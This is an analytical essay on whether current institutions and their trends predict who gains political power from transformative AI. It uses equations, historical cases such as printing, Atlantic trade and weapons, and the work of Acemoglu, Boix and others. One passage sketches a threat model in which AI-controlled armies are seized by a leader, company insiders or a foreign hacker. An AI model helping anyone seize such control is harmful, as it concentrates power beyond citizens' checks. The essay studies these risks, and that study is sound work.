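# Do existing institutions and their trends predict who gains power from transformative AI?

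## The question and how it can be tested

When a technology changes how most of an economy works, political power may stay with whoever held it, spread to people who had little, or become concentrated in fewer hands. Economists, historians and political scientists disagree about which happens. Anyone forecasting the political effects of artificial intelligence has to take a side, because the best available evidence is the present state of societies and the record of earlier technologies.

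Printing shows how hard the historical record is to interpret. Movable type appeared in Mainz, in the Holy Roman Empire, around 1450. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) count more than 110 presses in Western European towns by 1480. The presses helped to break the Catholic Church's hold on much of the region. In *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. In the Ottoman Empire, Jewish immigrants from Spain set up a press in Istanbul in 1493, but the sultans did not sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish until the 1720s, and only 33 books appeared in the rest of that century. Neither empire was a democracy. One difference was that a printer in trouble in Europe could move to another ruler's territory. The contrast alone fits two readings,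 since politics may have decided what the press would do, or the press may have changed politics wherever it could spread freely.

### The terms

Economists class printing, steam power and electricity as general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, set three conditions for such a technology: many sectors use it, it has room to keep improving, and it makes research more productive in the industries that use it, which leads to further inventions. The effects can take a long time to appear. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830 because the sectors that used it early were a small part of the economy. Any test therefore has to specify when to measure the effects, and measuring too early will show none.

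Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and complains that most readers imagine something much smaller. It judges that the industrial revolution changed measures of human well-being and empowerment more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI "transformative" if its effects resemble those of electricity, and reserve "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Change on that larger scale raises the hardest questions about power.

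Nobody can apply a definition of transformative AI based on its consequences until those consequences arrive. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek instead define it by capability, as systems that match or exceed human thinking in virtually every domain. Both definitions cover AI that does most of the work people now do.

Institutions are the rules and arrangements that govern economic life and that assign and limit political power. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose work on institutions won a Nobel prize, counts property rights, market regulation and public education among the economic ones. *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity* (Acemoglu, 2025) includes both the text of a law and the way officials interpret and enforce it.

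Political openness is a narrower concept, meaning how far people outside the ruling group can choose, criticise and constrain those in power. Property can be secure without it. English planters in colonial Barbados held their estates safely while the enslaved majority had no right even to their own labour. Concentration is how much political power, wealth or control of a market a few actors hold, and it can be high even in a fairly open country. The United States held competitive elections at the end of the nineteenth century while Standard Oil, Carnegie Steel and a few other companies dominated their industries and, in Acemoglu's account, gained political power as they did so.

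Formal power is what the rules grant, such as a vote or a veto, while actual power is what a group can obtain through wealth, organisation or force. Acemoglu calls these *de jure* and *de facto* power. A crowd that can threaten a revolution has actual power but no formal power, and it usually loses its advantage once people go home. A technology could shift actual power for years before anyone amended a constitution, and researchers who scored only the written rules would miss the shift.

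### Power between whom?

Discussions of who will gain from AI often conflate the distribution of power between citizens and rulers, between firms and states, and between countries. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists decision-making power, geoeconomics and income distribution as separate problems.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses armies controlled by AI systems. Whoever gains control of those systems might be able to seize the country. That could be, for example, a leader already in office, people at the company that built the systems, or a foreign enemy that hacks into them.

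The means of control also differ from one relationship to another. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists voting, protest and public opinion among citizens' checks on the state, while companies have lobbying, donations and ownership of infrastructure that the state depends on. It also treats AI systems themselves as a centre of power, which has no counterpart in the history of printing or electricity. Market power and political power can reinforce each other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, draws on the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a dominant firm has both the means and the motive to acquire political influence. The study also describes how a state with jurisdiction over a central point in the chain can deny rivals access. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work in which workers in countries that only buy AI could face both job losses and lower purchasing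 power, because the monopolists that supply it extract the surplus.

These distributions can move in opposite directions. A government that nationalised its leading AI company would gain power relative to firms, and perhaps to other countries, while its own citizens might have less control over it than before. Forecasters therefore have to specify which relationship they mean. The test below concerns citizens and rulers. For the other two relationships, a researcher would replace openness with another measure, such as a firm's share of a market or a country's share of computing power.

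### The equation

Suppose researchers score every country from 0 (closed) to 10 (open). Two countries both score 6 today, but ten years ago one scored 4 and the other scored 8. They have the same level but different trends, because the first is opening by two points a decade and the second is closing at the same speed. A forecaster who looks only at levels would expect the same future for both.

Level, trend and technology fit into one equation:

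*openness afterwards = a + b (openness before) + c (technology) + d (openness before × technology) + g (prior trend) + error*

Openness is a society's score minus 5, the midpoint of the scale, so a score of 7 enters as +2 and a score of 3 as −2. Technology is 1 for a society that has it and 0 for one that does not. The coefficient *a* is any drift that all societies share, and *b* is how much of its earlier position a society keeps, with *b* = 1 meaning all of it. The coefficient *c* is the part of the technology's effect that is the same for every society, and *d* is the part that depends on where the society started. The weight of the trend is *g*. With *b* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the other coefficients at zero, the two countries that score 6 would finish at 7 and 5.

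Each view of how technology affects power amounts to a guess about these numbers. Persistence means a large *b*, with *c* and *d* near zero. Amplification, in which open societies become more open and closed ones more closed, means a positive *d*. Levelling, in which the technology opens politics most where it was most closed, means a negative *d*. People who think the technology itself opens or closes politics expect a large *c*, positive or negative. If the error is large, choice and accident may explain much of the outcome.

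For example, two countries start with scores of 7 and 3, which are +2 and −2 relative to 5, and both adopt the technology. If *a*, *g* and the error are zero, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the first country moves to 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, which is a score of 8, and the second falls to a score of 2.

| Case | *b* | *c* | *d* | Country at 7 ends at | Country at 3 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
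| Amplification | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Levelling | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Equal push from the technology | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Drift to the middle, technology irrelevant | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Countries converge under both levelling and drift to the middle, but the technology causes the convergence only under levelling. Under drift, it would have happened anyway. Only a comparison with societies that did not have the technology can distinguish the two.

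Acemoglu's own position is harder to place in the table. He argues that at a critical juncture, a period in which institutions are unusually easy to change, the same shock can improve one country's institutions and worsen another's, and that small initial differences may be enough to make them diverge. The divergence will show up as a positive *d* if researchers have measured the differences that matter; otherwise it will be part of the error and look like luck. Costa Rica and Guatemala once belonged to the same colonial kingdom, but after independence Guatemala became much more repressive than Costa Rica. Acemoglu attributes this partly to differences in the size of their farms and indigenous populations. An openness score from just before independence would probably have captured neither.

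### Predicting an outcome and explaining it

When *b* is high, earlier institutions predict later ones well even if the technology had no effect on them. In the persistence case, a forecaster who knew nothing about printing could guess "no change" and be exactly right. A strong correlation between openness before and after a technology is therefore poor evidence that the technology favoured open societies, or that it had any political effect.

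The opposite mistake is also possible. If *b* and *d* are both 0.5, the countries at 7 and 3 stay there, although without the technology they would have drifted to 6 and 4. The technology has kept the gap from narrowing, but the record shows no change in either country.

Things get worse when every society receives the technology at about the same time. The technology term is then 1 everywhere, and the equation shrinks to this:

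*openness afterwards = (a + c) + (b + d) (openness before) + g (prior trend) + error*

Researchers can estimate the two sums but cannot separate the parts of either one, no matter how many countries they add. The sums are enough for a forecast if the next technology works like the last, but a government deciding whether to slow the technology down needs the separate parts to work out what would happen otherwise.

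To identify causes, economists look for an instrument, which is something that put the technology in some places and not others for reasons unconnected with politics. Rubin used a city's distance from Mainz, the birthplace of printing. The idea is that cities near Mainz were likelier to get a press early, whatever their citizens thought of the pope, so any extra Protestantism there should come from the press. The inference fails if nearness to Mainz encouraged Protestantism in some other way. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016), in *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation*, regard instruments as a real advance on simple correlation because they help with omitted causes and reverse causation, but caution that the Holy Roman Empire is just one case.

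### When rulers choose the technology

The main obstacle to a clean test is that rulers and dominant firms often decide whether, when and in what form a technology is adopted. When they do, the technology term in the equation is partly a result of openness before adoption.

Coşgel and colleagues use a small model of the ruler's decision. In it, θ is how far people may use the technology, from 1 (not at all) up to θ\*, the most productive use. Output is proportional to θ. The share of output that the ruler can collect in tax is proportional to *e*<sup>γθ</sup>, because new uses may strengthen (γ > 0) or weaken (γ < 0) the public's belief in his right to rule. His revenue is therefore proportional to θ*e*<sup>γθ</sup>. If γ is above −1/θ\*, he maximizes revenue by leaving the technology alone. If γ is below −1, he maximizes it by suppressing the technology. Between those values, he permits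 uses up to θ = −1/γ and forbids the rest.

Suppose full use would double output, so that θ\* = 2, and γ = −0.8. The ruler stops at θ = 1.25, which gives society a quarter of the possible gain. He goes no further because unrestricted use would bring him less revenue than a complete ban. On this account, the sultans welcomed firearms because they made taxes easier to collect, and held back the press because it threatened the religious scholars who gave their rule legitimacy.

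Now suppose the country at 7 admits the press, the country at 3 keeps it out, and neither country's openness changes. Someone who compares them afterwards will find the country with the press four points more open and may credit the press. Adjusting for earlier openness helps only if some closed countries adopted the press and some open ones did not. Even then, the closed countries that adopted it are unrepresentative, since their rulers probably let it in because they expected it to do them no harm or because they had a version they could control. The technology would then look safe for autocrats because the rulers it would have harmed had kept it out.

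The sign of *d* can depend on which places are compared. The contrast between the two empires suggests a positive *d*. But Dittmar and Seabold's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* found that, within German-speaking Europe, competition among printers did more to spread Protestant ideas in the cities with the least autonomy, which points to a negative *d*.

A partial remedy is to date a technology from when it became available anywhere, rather than from when a ruler allowed it in. The Ottoman Empire then counts as having had printing since the 1450s, and the sultans' restrictions become part of what printing led to there. This suits a forecaster, who wants to know what follows when a technology appears in the world, whether or not it is blocked, but not someone who wants to know what effects presses have once people can use them freely. It also means that every society has the technology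 from the same year, so *c* and *d* again appear only within the sums.

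## The view that existing institutions decide who gains

One way to forecast who will gain from a new technology is to look at who holds power now. People in power can often decide where to allow the technology, who pays for it and who collects the early profits. Acemoglu has worked out the fullest version of this view, much of it with the economists Simon Johnson and James Robinson.

### How power renews itself

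Acemoglu describes a loop in which power and wealth shape each other. A society's political institutions and distribution of wealth both change slowly. The institutions determine who has formal power, while wealth and organisation determine who has actual power. People use both kinds of power to set the economic rules, such as who may enter a trade and whose property is safe. These rules affect how much the economy produces and who receives it, which determines the next distribution of wealth. The people in power also shape the next set of political institutions.

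Suppose landowners control a legislature and vote themselves a monopoly on grain exports. The monopoly makes them richer, and they spend part of the money on keeping control of the legislature. Unless something interrupts this cycle, they may hold power for generations, and a technology that reaches them first will help them keep it.

Acemoglu distinguishes persistence, in which institutions keep their original form, from path dependence, in which they change, sometimes completely, but their starting point influences the direction. If a colony becomes a military dictatorship, its institutions have changed, but the way the colonists ran it may explain why the generals could take over. A forecaster can rely on today's openness score if institutions persist. If they are path dependent, the score may leave out the features that will influence how they change, as in Costa Rica and Guatemala.

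Former European colonies suggest how long the effects can last. Where local diseases killed few Europeans, many settled, and ordinary settlers could resist harsh rule or move to open land. Where the diseases killed many, small groups of colonists more often forced the local population to work for them. Acemoglu reports that the death rates Europeans would have faced in the colonial period account for 41% of today's variation in the rule of law among these countries. That is a large share for conditions so old, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The rule-of-law measure also captures how well the law works, not how freely people can choose their rulers.

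### Why rulers turn down a richer economy

Institutions also last because powerful people block changes that would make the whole country richer. Some do this to protect their income. In the second half of the nineteenth century, many Black farmers in what is now South Africa were prospering from new markets. The British and Dutch colonists wanted cheap labour and no competition, so they took land from these farmers.

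Others fear for their position, even where they could tax the gains. Acemoglu uses a short calculation to show when this fear is decisive. Let *C* be what the rulers receive each year if they keep a technology out, *A* what they receive if they admit it and stay in power, and *B* what they receive if they admit it and then lose power. They lose power with probability *p* in the year after they admit it; if they survive that year, they are safe. They value each year at δ times the year before it, where δ is less than 1. The two choices are worth:

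*keep it out: C / (1 − δ)*

*admit it: A + δ[(1 − p)A + pB] / (1 − δ)*

The rulers refuse if δ is greater than (*A* − *C*) / [*p*(*A* − *B*)]. With *C* = 10, *A* = 12, *B* = 4 and *p* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Rulers with a δ of 0.9 therefore refuse, because refusing is worth 100 to them and admitting is worth 84. If *p*, their risk of losing power, were 0.1, admitting would be worth about 113 and they would accept.

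Two results are surprising. Patient rulers are more likely to refuse a technology because they care more about the years of power they might lose. Secure rulers are more likely to accept it, so a strong autocracy may adopt it faster than a shaky one.

Rulers can also allow a technology but control it, by increasing surveillance or by putting the new businesses in the hands of allies, as when generals became business owners in Egypt. If control lowers the rulers' yearly gain from 12 to 11 but cuts the risk from 0.5 to 0.1, the controlled version is worth about 104, more than either a ban or free adoption at the original risk. Forecasters will miss this outcome if they expect autocrats either to ban a technology or to open up because of it.

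In the nineteenth century, rulers in Russia and the Habsburg Empire resisted railways and factories because they feared these would lead to unrest. Friedrich von Gentz, a senior Habsburg official, asked how the government could rule the masses if they became well-off and independent.

The loop can also produce peaceful reform. When the poor organise and threaten a revolution, the rich may promise them a larger share, but the promise is hard to believe because the rich can break it once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because it turns their temporary gain in actual power into a lasting gain in formal power. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the extension of the franchise in this way.

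### When small differences grow

Most of the time, the loop changes a society slowly. Small differences matter more at a critical juncture because the shock raises both the gains from reform and the threat to the people in charge. A region's diseases made little difference to its politics until Europeans without immunity arrived. Institutional differences between countries mattered much less for prosperity before countries could build factories. In the nineteenth century, these differences helped determine which countries industrialised, while much of South America went through civil wars.

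It is hard to predict which way a country will go. In medieval Venice, a few rich families used their wealth to monopolise politics and ended the city's long run of innovation. The United States had very concentrated industries around 1900 and might have gone the same way, but reformers passed antitrust laws and a federal income tax, and workers gained more room to bargain. Acemoglu can explain both outcomes after the fact, but he leaves it to future research to establish when critical junctures lead to better institutions, more resistance or the collapse of the state. His framework therefore gives forecasters a reason to expect differences to widen but no rule for predicting who will gain.

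He thinks AI may be another critical juncture. He attributes 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to automation, which he regards as a choice. Unions had weakened, managers had come to think they should put shareholders first, and technology companies preferred products that replace workers. AI could continue this pattern or make workers more productive, depending on regulation, incentives and what its developers want to build. In the worst case, companies automate tasks that people still do better, which reduces total output as well as wages.

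Acemoglu writes mostly about income here, but his loop connects income to power because workers who lose their bargaining position lose actual power, and with it some of their ability to defend the rules that protect them. He does not estimate the size of any of these effects for AI. His worst case depends on machines being worse than the people they replace, which would not be true of AI that could do most jobs better and more cheaply.

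### Atlantic trade and the power of kings

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) ran the closest statistical test of this view in *The Rise of Europe*, which examined what happened after Europeans opened sea routes to the Americas and around Africa to Asia. The researchers expected the new trade to enrich independent merchants where monarchs already faced limits, as in England and the Netherlands, and those merchants to use their money to limit the monarch further. In Spain and Portugal, where the crown controlled overseas trade, they expected the crown to take the profits itself.

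They scored 24 European countries at eight dates from 1300 to 1850. A score of 1 means that the ruler faced no regular limits, 3 means real but limited restraints, 5 means substantial ones, and 7 means that other bodies had at least as much authority as the ruler. They used an existing dataset for 1800 and 1850 where they could, and scored the earlier dates themselves, mainly from a historical encyclopedia. The "Atlantic traders" are Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. These are the average scores, weighted by population:

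| Group | 1500 | 1600 | 1700 | 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic traders | 1.75 | 1.62 | 1.83 | 4.00 |
| Rest of Western Europe | 1.99 | 1.54 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Eastern Europe | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The traders had no lead in 1500, so the later gap does not simply continue an old one. To find out whether the gains depended on where each trader started, the economists estimated an equation of this form:

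*limits on ruler = country's own average + change shared by all countries + β (trade) + γ (initial score × date) + η (trade × initial score) + error*

Trade is the logarithm of the yearly number of Atlantic voyages for the five traders and zero for all other countries. The initial score is a country's average for 1400 and 1500. The equation also allows Western Europe as a whole to change differently over time from other regions. The coefficient η has the same role as *d* in the equation for openness and technology, so a positive η means amplification.

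Without the interaction, β was 0.43 with a standard error of 0.06, so limits on rulers grew with trade. With it, η was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.11, and the effect of trade on a country with the lowest initial score fell to zero. The number of voyages rose about fortyfold between 1500 and 1800, or by 3.74 on the logarithmic scale. The interaction therefore implies that a trading country that started at 3 gained 0.44 × 2 × 3.74, or about 3.3 points, more than one that started at 1. For urbanisation, the coefficient of 0.021 implies an extra 15.7 percentage points for the country that started at 3.

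The initial score did not predict much by itself. When the economists left trade out altogether, countries that began with more limits on their rulers did not gain significantly more later. Venice and Genoa had fairly constrained governments in 1500 but poor access to the Atlantic, and they did not share in the growth. On this evidence, a forecaster needs to know both the institutions and the shock. (Printing in German-speaking Europe may have followed the opposite pattern.)

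Some details weaken the result. Only five countries traded, so the interaction depends on the differences among five starting scores. Weighting countries equally instead of by population lowers η to 0.26. Most of the gain also came late. The English Civil War ended in 1649 and Parliament deposed James II in 1688, yet in 1700 and 1750 the traders' extra gain since the Middle Ages was only about 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. It reached 2.07 only in 1800. By then France, by far the largest of the five, had gone through its revolution, and Acemoglu and his colleagues class France as absolutist at the start.

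The score also measures limits on the ruler's power, which is narrower than political openness. The winners included slave traders and colonial planters, and Acemoglu and colleagues call the new regimes oligarchic. Poland scored well for much of the period because its nobles could restrain the king, although its merchants had little protection.

### Could merchants afford a revolution?

Trade with the rest of the world was small next to the European economy, at less than 4% of Western Europe's output before 1800. For the argument to work, the profits only had to be large next to the cost of fighting a king. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate British profits from Atlantic trade, which for them includes trade with Asia, in the prices of 1600:

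| Period | Average yearly profit |
|---|---|
| 1576–1600 | £40,000 |
| 1601–1650 | £200,000 |
| 1651–1675 | £500,000 |
| 1676–1700 | £900,000 |
| 1701–1750 | £1.7 million |

The English crown's total revenue was about £500,000 in 1600 and £850,000 in 1640. A soldier cost roughly £20 a year, so £200,000 would have paid for 10,000 men, and Parliament had only 13,000 at Naseby, a major Civil War battle. The Earl of Warwick earned at least £50,000 in one year from privateering (licensed raiding of enemy ships) and used his fortune against Charles I. In 1688, merchants gave perhaps £800,000 to William of Orange, who replaced James II.

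The figure for 1601–1650, which matters most for the Civil War, is a rough estimate. The economists estimated profits from Asia at half of what the Dutch East India Company earned, then assumed that the New World brought in as much as Asia. The political evidence is firmer. Most merchants supported Parliament in the Civil War. In 1688 the East India Company, which owed its monopoly to the crown, supported James II, while traders trying to break into its markets backed the revolution.

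In Portugal, the navy doubled as a merchant fleet, and all spices had to pass through a royal trading house in Lisbon. Spain ran its colonial trade through a similar house in Seville. The English Parliament had blocked many royal attempts to create monopolies like these.

All of this concerns a trade shock, not a technology. Better ships made the voyages possible, but the money from trade changed politics, and it arrived through a few ports where a ruler could tax or seize it. Electricity or AI, by contrast, can spread through thousands of workplaces and change what workers, soldiers and officials can do. Geography also determined which countries had easy access to the Atlantic, so researchers could compare places with and without the shock. That comparison will be harder for a technology that reaches everyone at once.

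### DeLong's objection

In Equitable Growth's *How Key Was the Seventeenth-Eighteenth Century Commercial Revolution to the Eighteenth-Nineteenth Century* (2014), the economic historian Brad DeLong calls this account too simple and thinks it has the starting positions wrong. In 1500, he argues, Spain and Portugal had weaker crowns and stronger representative bodies than England. Aragon had a long tradition of limited monarchy, and in 1520 Castilian towns rebelled against Charles I of Spain on a larger scale than any revolt in sixteenth-century England. The Wars of the Roses had destroyed much of the English nobility and left the Tudors with few rivals.

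DeLong offers other reasons why the countries diverged. Spain's treasure arrived as silver and gold, which a king could spend at once, while England's trade brought in goods that merchants had to sell before the treasury could benefit. England later had Scottish and German kings, whom its politicians did not trust with the powers they had allowed the Tudors. Spain spent its money on religious wars, while England spent its money on a navy that protected trade. England also had cheap coal. DeLong suspects that the Tudors would have used American silver just as the Spanish kings did, though he admits he could not defend every part of his argument.

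Acemoglu and colleagues had already answered part of this in their 2005 paper. They accepted that some historians had exaggerated Spanish absolutism, but replied that the Spanish crown could create monopolies and raise taxes in ways that English monarchs could not. They also repeated their analysis with older scores that DeLong had helped produce, and got very similar results.

Parliamentary records nonetheless support DeLong on the starting point. Between 1475 and 1524, the parliaments of England, Castile and Portugal met about equally often. Castile's parliament met almost continuously under Philip II and Philip III. In the middle of the seventeenth century, English institutions improved while those in Spain and Portugal began to weaken. When economic historians replaced the 2005 scores with revised ones, they could not reproduce the result.

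This is a serious problem for the claim that a country's general openness determined what trade did to its politics. Both sides do agree on a narrower claim, that Atlantic wealth went straight to the Spanish crown but mostly reached English merchants first. To forecast the effects of a new resource, it may be more useful to ask who can own, license or tax it than how open the country is overall.

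### Consent before bureaucracy

In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage looks instead at the order in which countries acquired their institutions. He calls a system an early democracy if its rulers needed the consent of a council or assembly. In *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he told Democracy Paradox that early democracy arose independently in many parts of the world, and gave the Huron people of North America as one example. Ancient China, by contrast, developed autocracy.

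Early democracy often went with a weak state. Diplomacy & Commerce notes that medieval European rulers collected barely 1% in tax. Once central bureaucracies existed, they were hard to dismantle and adapted well to new technologies. According to Stasavage, a society that establishes government by consent first can add a bureaucracy later without sliding into autocracy. If the bureaucracy comes first, the ruler needs others' consent less.

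A forecaster should therefore measure a government's administrative capacity as well as its openness. Two fairly closed countries may get the same openness score even though officials in one can tax and monitor everyone and those in the other can barely collect customs duties. A technology that helps officials keep records and watch people will be more useful to the first government.

Stasavage's sequence fits much of Western Europe, where, according to *The Medieval Roots of Democracy* (2015), strong limits on rulers were already in place when large-scale state-building began after the military changes of the sixteenth century. A researcher also cannot infer state capacity from limits on rulers, or the reverse. Henriques, Karaman and Palma found capable states under unconstrained rulers and weak states under constrained ones in *State capacity and executive constraints in early modern Europe*.

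Francis Fukuyama argues instead that countries do better to build an effective bureaucracy before they democratise, because politicians in a young democracy will otherwise use public jobs and money to reward their followers. The Loop's *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development* disputes this. That disagreement is mainly about economic growth and mass elections, while Stasavage is concerned with much older councils and assemblies, so both his sequence and Fukuyama's could be good advice. Denmark, however, shows that a bureaucracy developed without consent does not rule out democracy later, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Stasavage. It built a capable state under an absolute monarchy that lasted from 1660 until the middle of the nineteenth century, and it is now one of the most democratic countries in the world.

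### Computers and the people already in charge

In *Computers and Politics* (1982), James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer studied American local governments that had begun to use computers. They concluded that computers mostly reinforced the power of whichever group was already dominant, which might be a strong mayor in one city and a professional manager in another. That group controlled the budget, so it could choose which records to computerise and who would see the results. Other observers had expected computers to give power to technical experts, spread it among many groups, or simply make management more rational.

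Computers at that time were expensive, and a central office bought and ran them, so the people in charge could easily control them. The finding may not apply to a technology that junior staff and citizens can buy for themselves.

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, reached a broader conclusion from projects that brought computers to poor communities. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he argues that technology multiplies the intentions and abilities that people already have and cannot replace missing ones. A good school gets more from a computer than a bad school does. Technology also widens differences between people because some have better access to it, more skill in using it, or stronger reasons to use it well.

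The effect of multiplying people's abilities depends on what they intend to do with them. Suppose a technology raises everyone's ability to organise by 20%. A group that scores 7 rises to 8.4 and a group that scores 3 rises to 3.6, so the gap widens even though both can do more. But the same technology also makes a government that wants to silence its critics better at doing so. Closed societies become more closed only if the rulers' ability to repress grows faster than the public's ability to resist. Toyama's rule does not determine which grows faster, because both sides have the technology.

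### Which countries gain

Institutions may also decide which countries gain power over others. In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. He says national power depends more on how widely a country's industries learn to use it, which takes ordinary engineers as well as brilliant ones.

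His main example is the machine tools that made interchangeable parts possible. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were more advanced in science than the United States and built very sophisticated tools. But American companies used such tools across many more industries, and the United States became the leading economic power. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but taught them theory and gave them few links to industry. American universities, private institutes and trade associations taught practical engineering and spread common standards across industries.

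Ding expects AI to follow a similar course, with perhaps four decades between the main advances and their effect on national productivity. He recommends that governments help smaller companies buy expertise from universities and leading firms. He also thinks China's government may slow AI's spread by setting technical standards before anyone knows enough about the technology. He gave this interview before the release of ChatGPT, and his timetable depends on AI needing as many newly trained people as machine tools did. AI that can explain itself to its users, or do the engineering itself, could spread faster.

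Ding's argument concerns the strength of countries, and the people inside them may fare differently. Standard Oil and Carnegie Steel came to dominate their industries in the same decades that the United States overtook Britain. Political openness does not explain why the United States pulled ahead very well, since Britain had a parliamentary government and still fell behind.

The institutions that mattered most were also quite new. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave the states land to fund colleges to teach agriculture and the mechanical arts. According to Ding, the number of universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades, and many of them trained engineers. A forecaster in 1860 who ranked countries by their technical schools would probably have underrated the United States.

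## The views that the technology, or the struggle over it, decides

Some writers give existing institutions a much smaller role. One group thinks a technology's own features, such as what it costs and how many people it takes to run, push every society in the same direction. Another thinks the outcome depends on who wins the fight over how people use the technology, and that nobody can predict the winner from the technology or the constitution.

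### Cheap and expensive weapons

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay published in *Tribune* in October 1945, George Orwell argued that the bomb's political effects depended on how difficult it was to make, a question he complained newspapers had hardly asked. He thought an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when that weapon is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

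Orwell's main example was the musket, which could be made almost anywhere. He thought it made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but dozens of countries could still produce it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgarians and Moroccans could fight for independence, sometimes successfully. After that, he thought, every advance favoured governments with heavy industry. He counted five states able to fight a major war in 1939 and three in 1945. An atomic bomb that only three or four countries could build would continue this trend. He thought that if the bomb had been as cheap to make as an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, and perhaps civilisation too.

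Orwell's rule applies to a country whatever its constitution. In the equation for openness and technology, *c* is negative when the weapon is expensive and positive when it is cheap. Orwell allowed for exceptions, and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nobody can counter it.

He wrongly expected the bomb to make the outlook for colonised peoples even more hopeless. Most European colonies became independent within about thirty years, and the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to more than 140 in 1975. A defender of the rule could reply that independence movements fought with rifles and grenades, which the bomb had not made obsolete. That may be right, but it makes the rule harder to use, because a forecaster in 1945 would have had to know which weapon would count as dominant.

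Orwell's question has two answers for AI, because training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, while running a model released for download takes far less hardware.

### What a technology requires

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished two claims that people often confuse: the strong claim that a technology cannot work without a particular form of authority, and the weaker claim that it suits one form better than others but could work under several.

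Winner thought the strong claim was true of the atomic bomb. Any country that has one needs a strict chain of command to guard it and decide on its use, whether or not the country holds elections. Solar power is an example of the weaker claim. Its supporters often expect it to suit a decentralised and democratic society because households can own panels, but one large company could also own all the panels.

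He also asked whether the authority stays inside the technical system. A ship in a storm needs a captain, but that does not mean the passengers' country needs a dictator. Nuclear power worried him more because, if reactors ran on recycled plutonium, governments might start watching and searching ordinary citizens to prevent thefts. The plant's strict controls would then extend to the society around it.

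A single country that ran a nuclear arsenal safely by popular vote would refute the strong claim about the bomb, while the weaker claim about solar power could still hold despite many exceptions. Neither claim is enough to forecast how open a country will be. The United States, Britain, France and India all keep nuclear weapons under tight command and also hold competitive elections.

### The price of keeping people from voting

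The political scientist Carles Boix, in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), explains the link between technology and politics through a choice between democracy and dictatorship. People who lose an election have to live with policies they dislike. If they support a dictatorship instead, someone has to pay to keep the rest of the population out of politics. They accept democracy if losing elections would hurt them less than excluding others would.

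Suppose a rich minority expects the majority to tax it 30 a year, and excluding the majority from power would cost 40. The minority accepts elections. If rising inequality increases the expected tax to 50, or better surveillance cuts the cost of exclusion to 20, the minority does better under a dictatorship. Economic growth favours democracy because an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. Wealth that can be moved abroad also favours democracy, because its owners have less to fear from a hostile government.

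Boix uses this reasoning to explain two centuries of politics. The early factories replaced artisans with low-paid, unskilled workers, and the resulting inequality and conflict made full democracy impossible. Assembly lines and electric motors later created demand for semi-skilled and skilled workers, whose wages rose. Income inequality in North Atlantic economies fell from a Gini coefficient of about 0.5 or higher in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 by the mid-twentieth, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has it all). By then democracy was secure in the advanced economies. Computers partly reversed this. Between 1975 and 2016, output per worker in the United States doubled while median earnings stayed flat.

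Weapons affect how easily a government can exclude its citizens. The stronger it is relative to them, the more easily it can do so. Communication can help either side, because protesters need to know that others will join them, and dictators need to know which of their apparent supporters are lying.

Boix considers two futures for AI. In the first, which he thought more likely when he wrote in 2021, it replaces everyone except highly skilled workers. In the second, it replaces all workers, and the owners of capital receive all the income from production. Both raise inequality. He still thinks democracy is unlikely to collapse in rich countries, where politicians who ignore people made worse off risk losing office. Of the 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none happened in a country with an income per person above $10,000. He is more pessimistic about poorer countries, because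 robots may allow companies to bring factories back to rich ones.

The income pattern is weaker protection than it looks. The pattern ends in 2007, and Hungary was well above $10,000 when V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates political systems, reclassified it as an electoral autocracy. Boix raises the possibility that the low inequality of the twentieth century, rather than high income, kept democracies stable. He answers that rich countries have largely eliminated the extreme poverty that once contributed to revolts, and that high development seems to cancel the effect of inequality on democratic stability. But the countries behind that finding still needed most of their citizens as workers. Boix notes that AI companies with few employees would have less reason to support spending on schools and health care. They could also use their money to stop politicians from responding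 to voters. In the United States, the richest 0.01% of households gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012.

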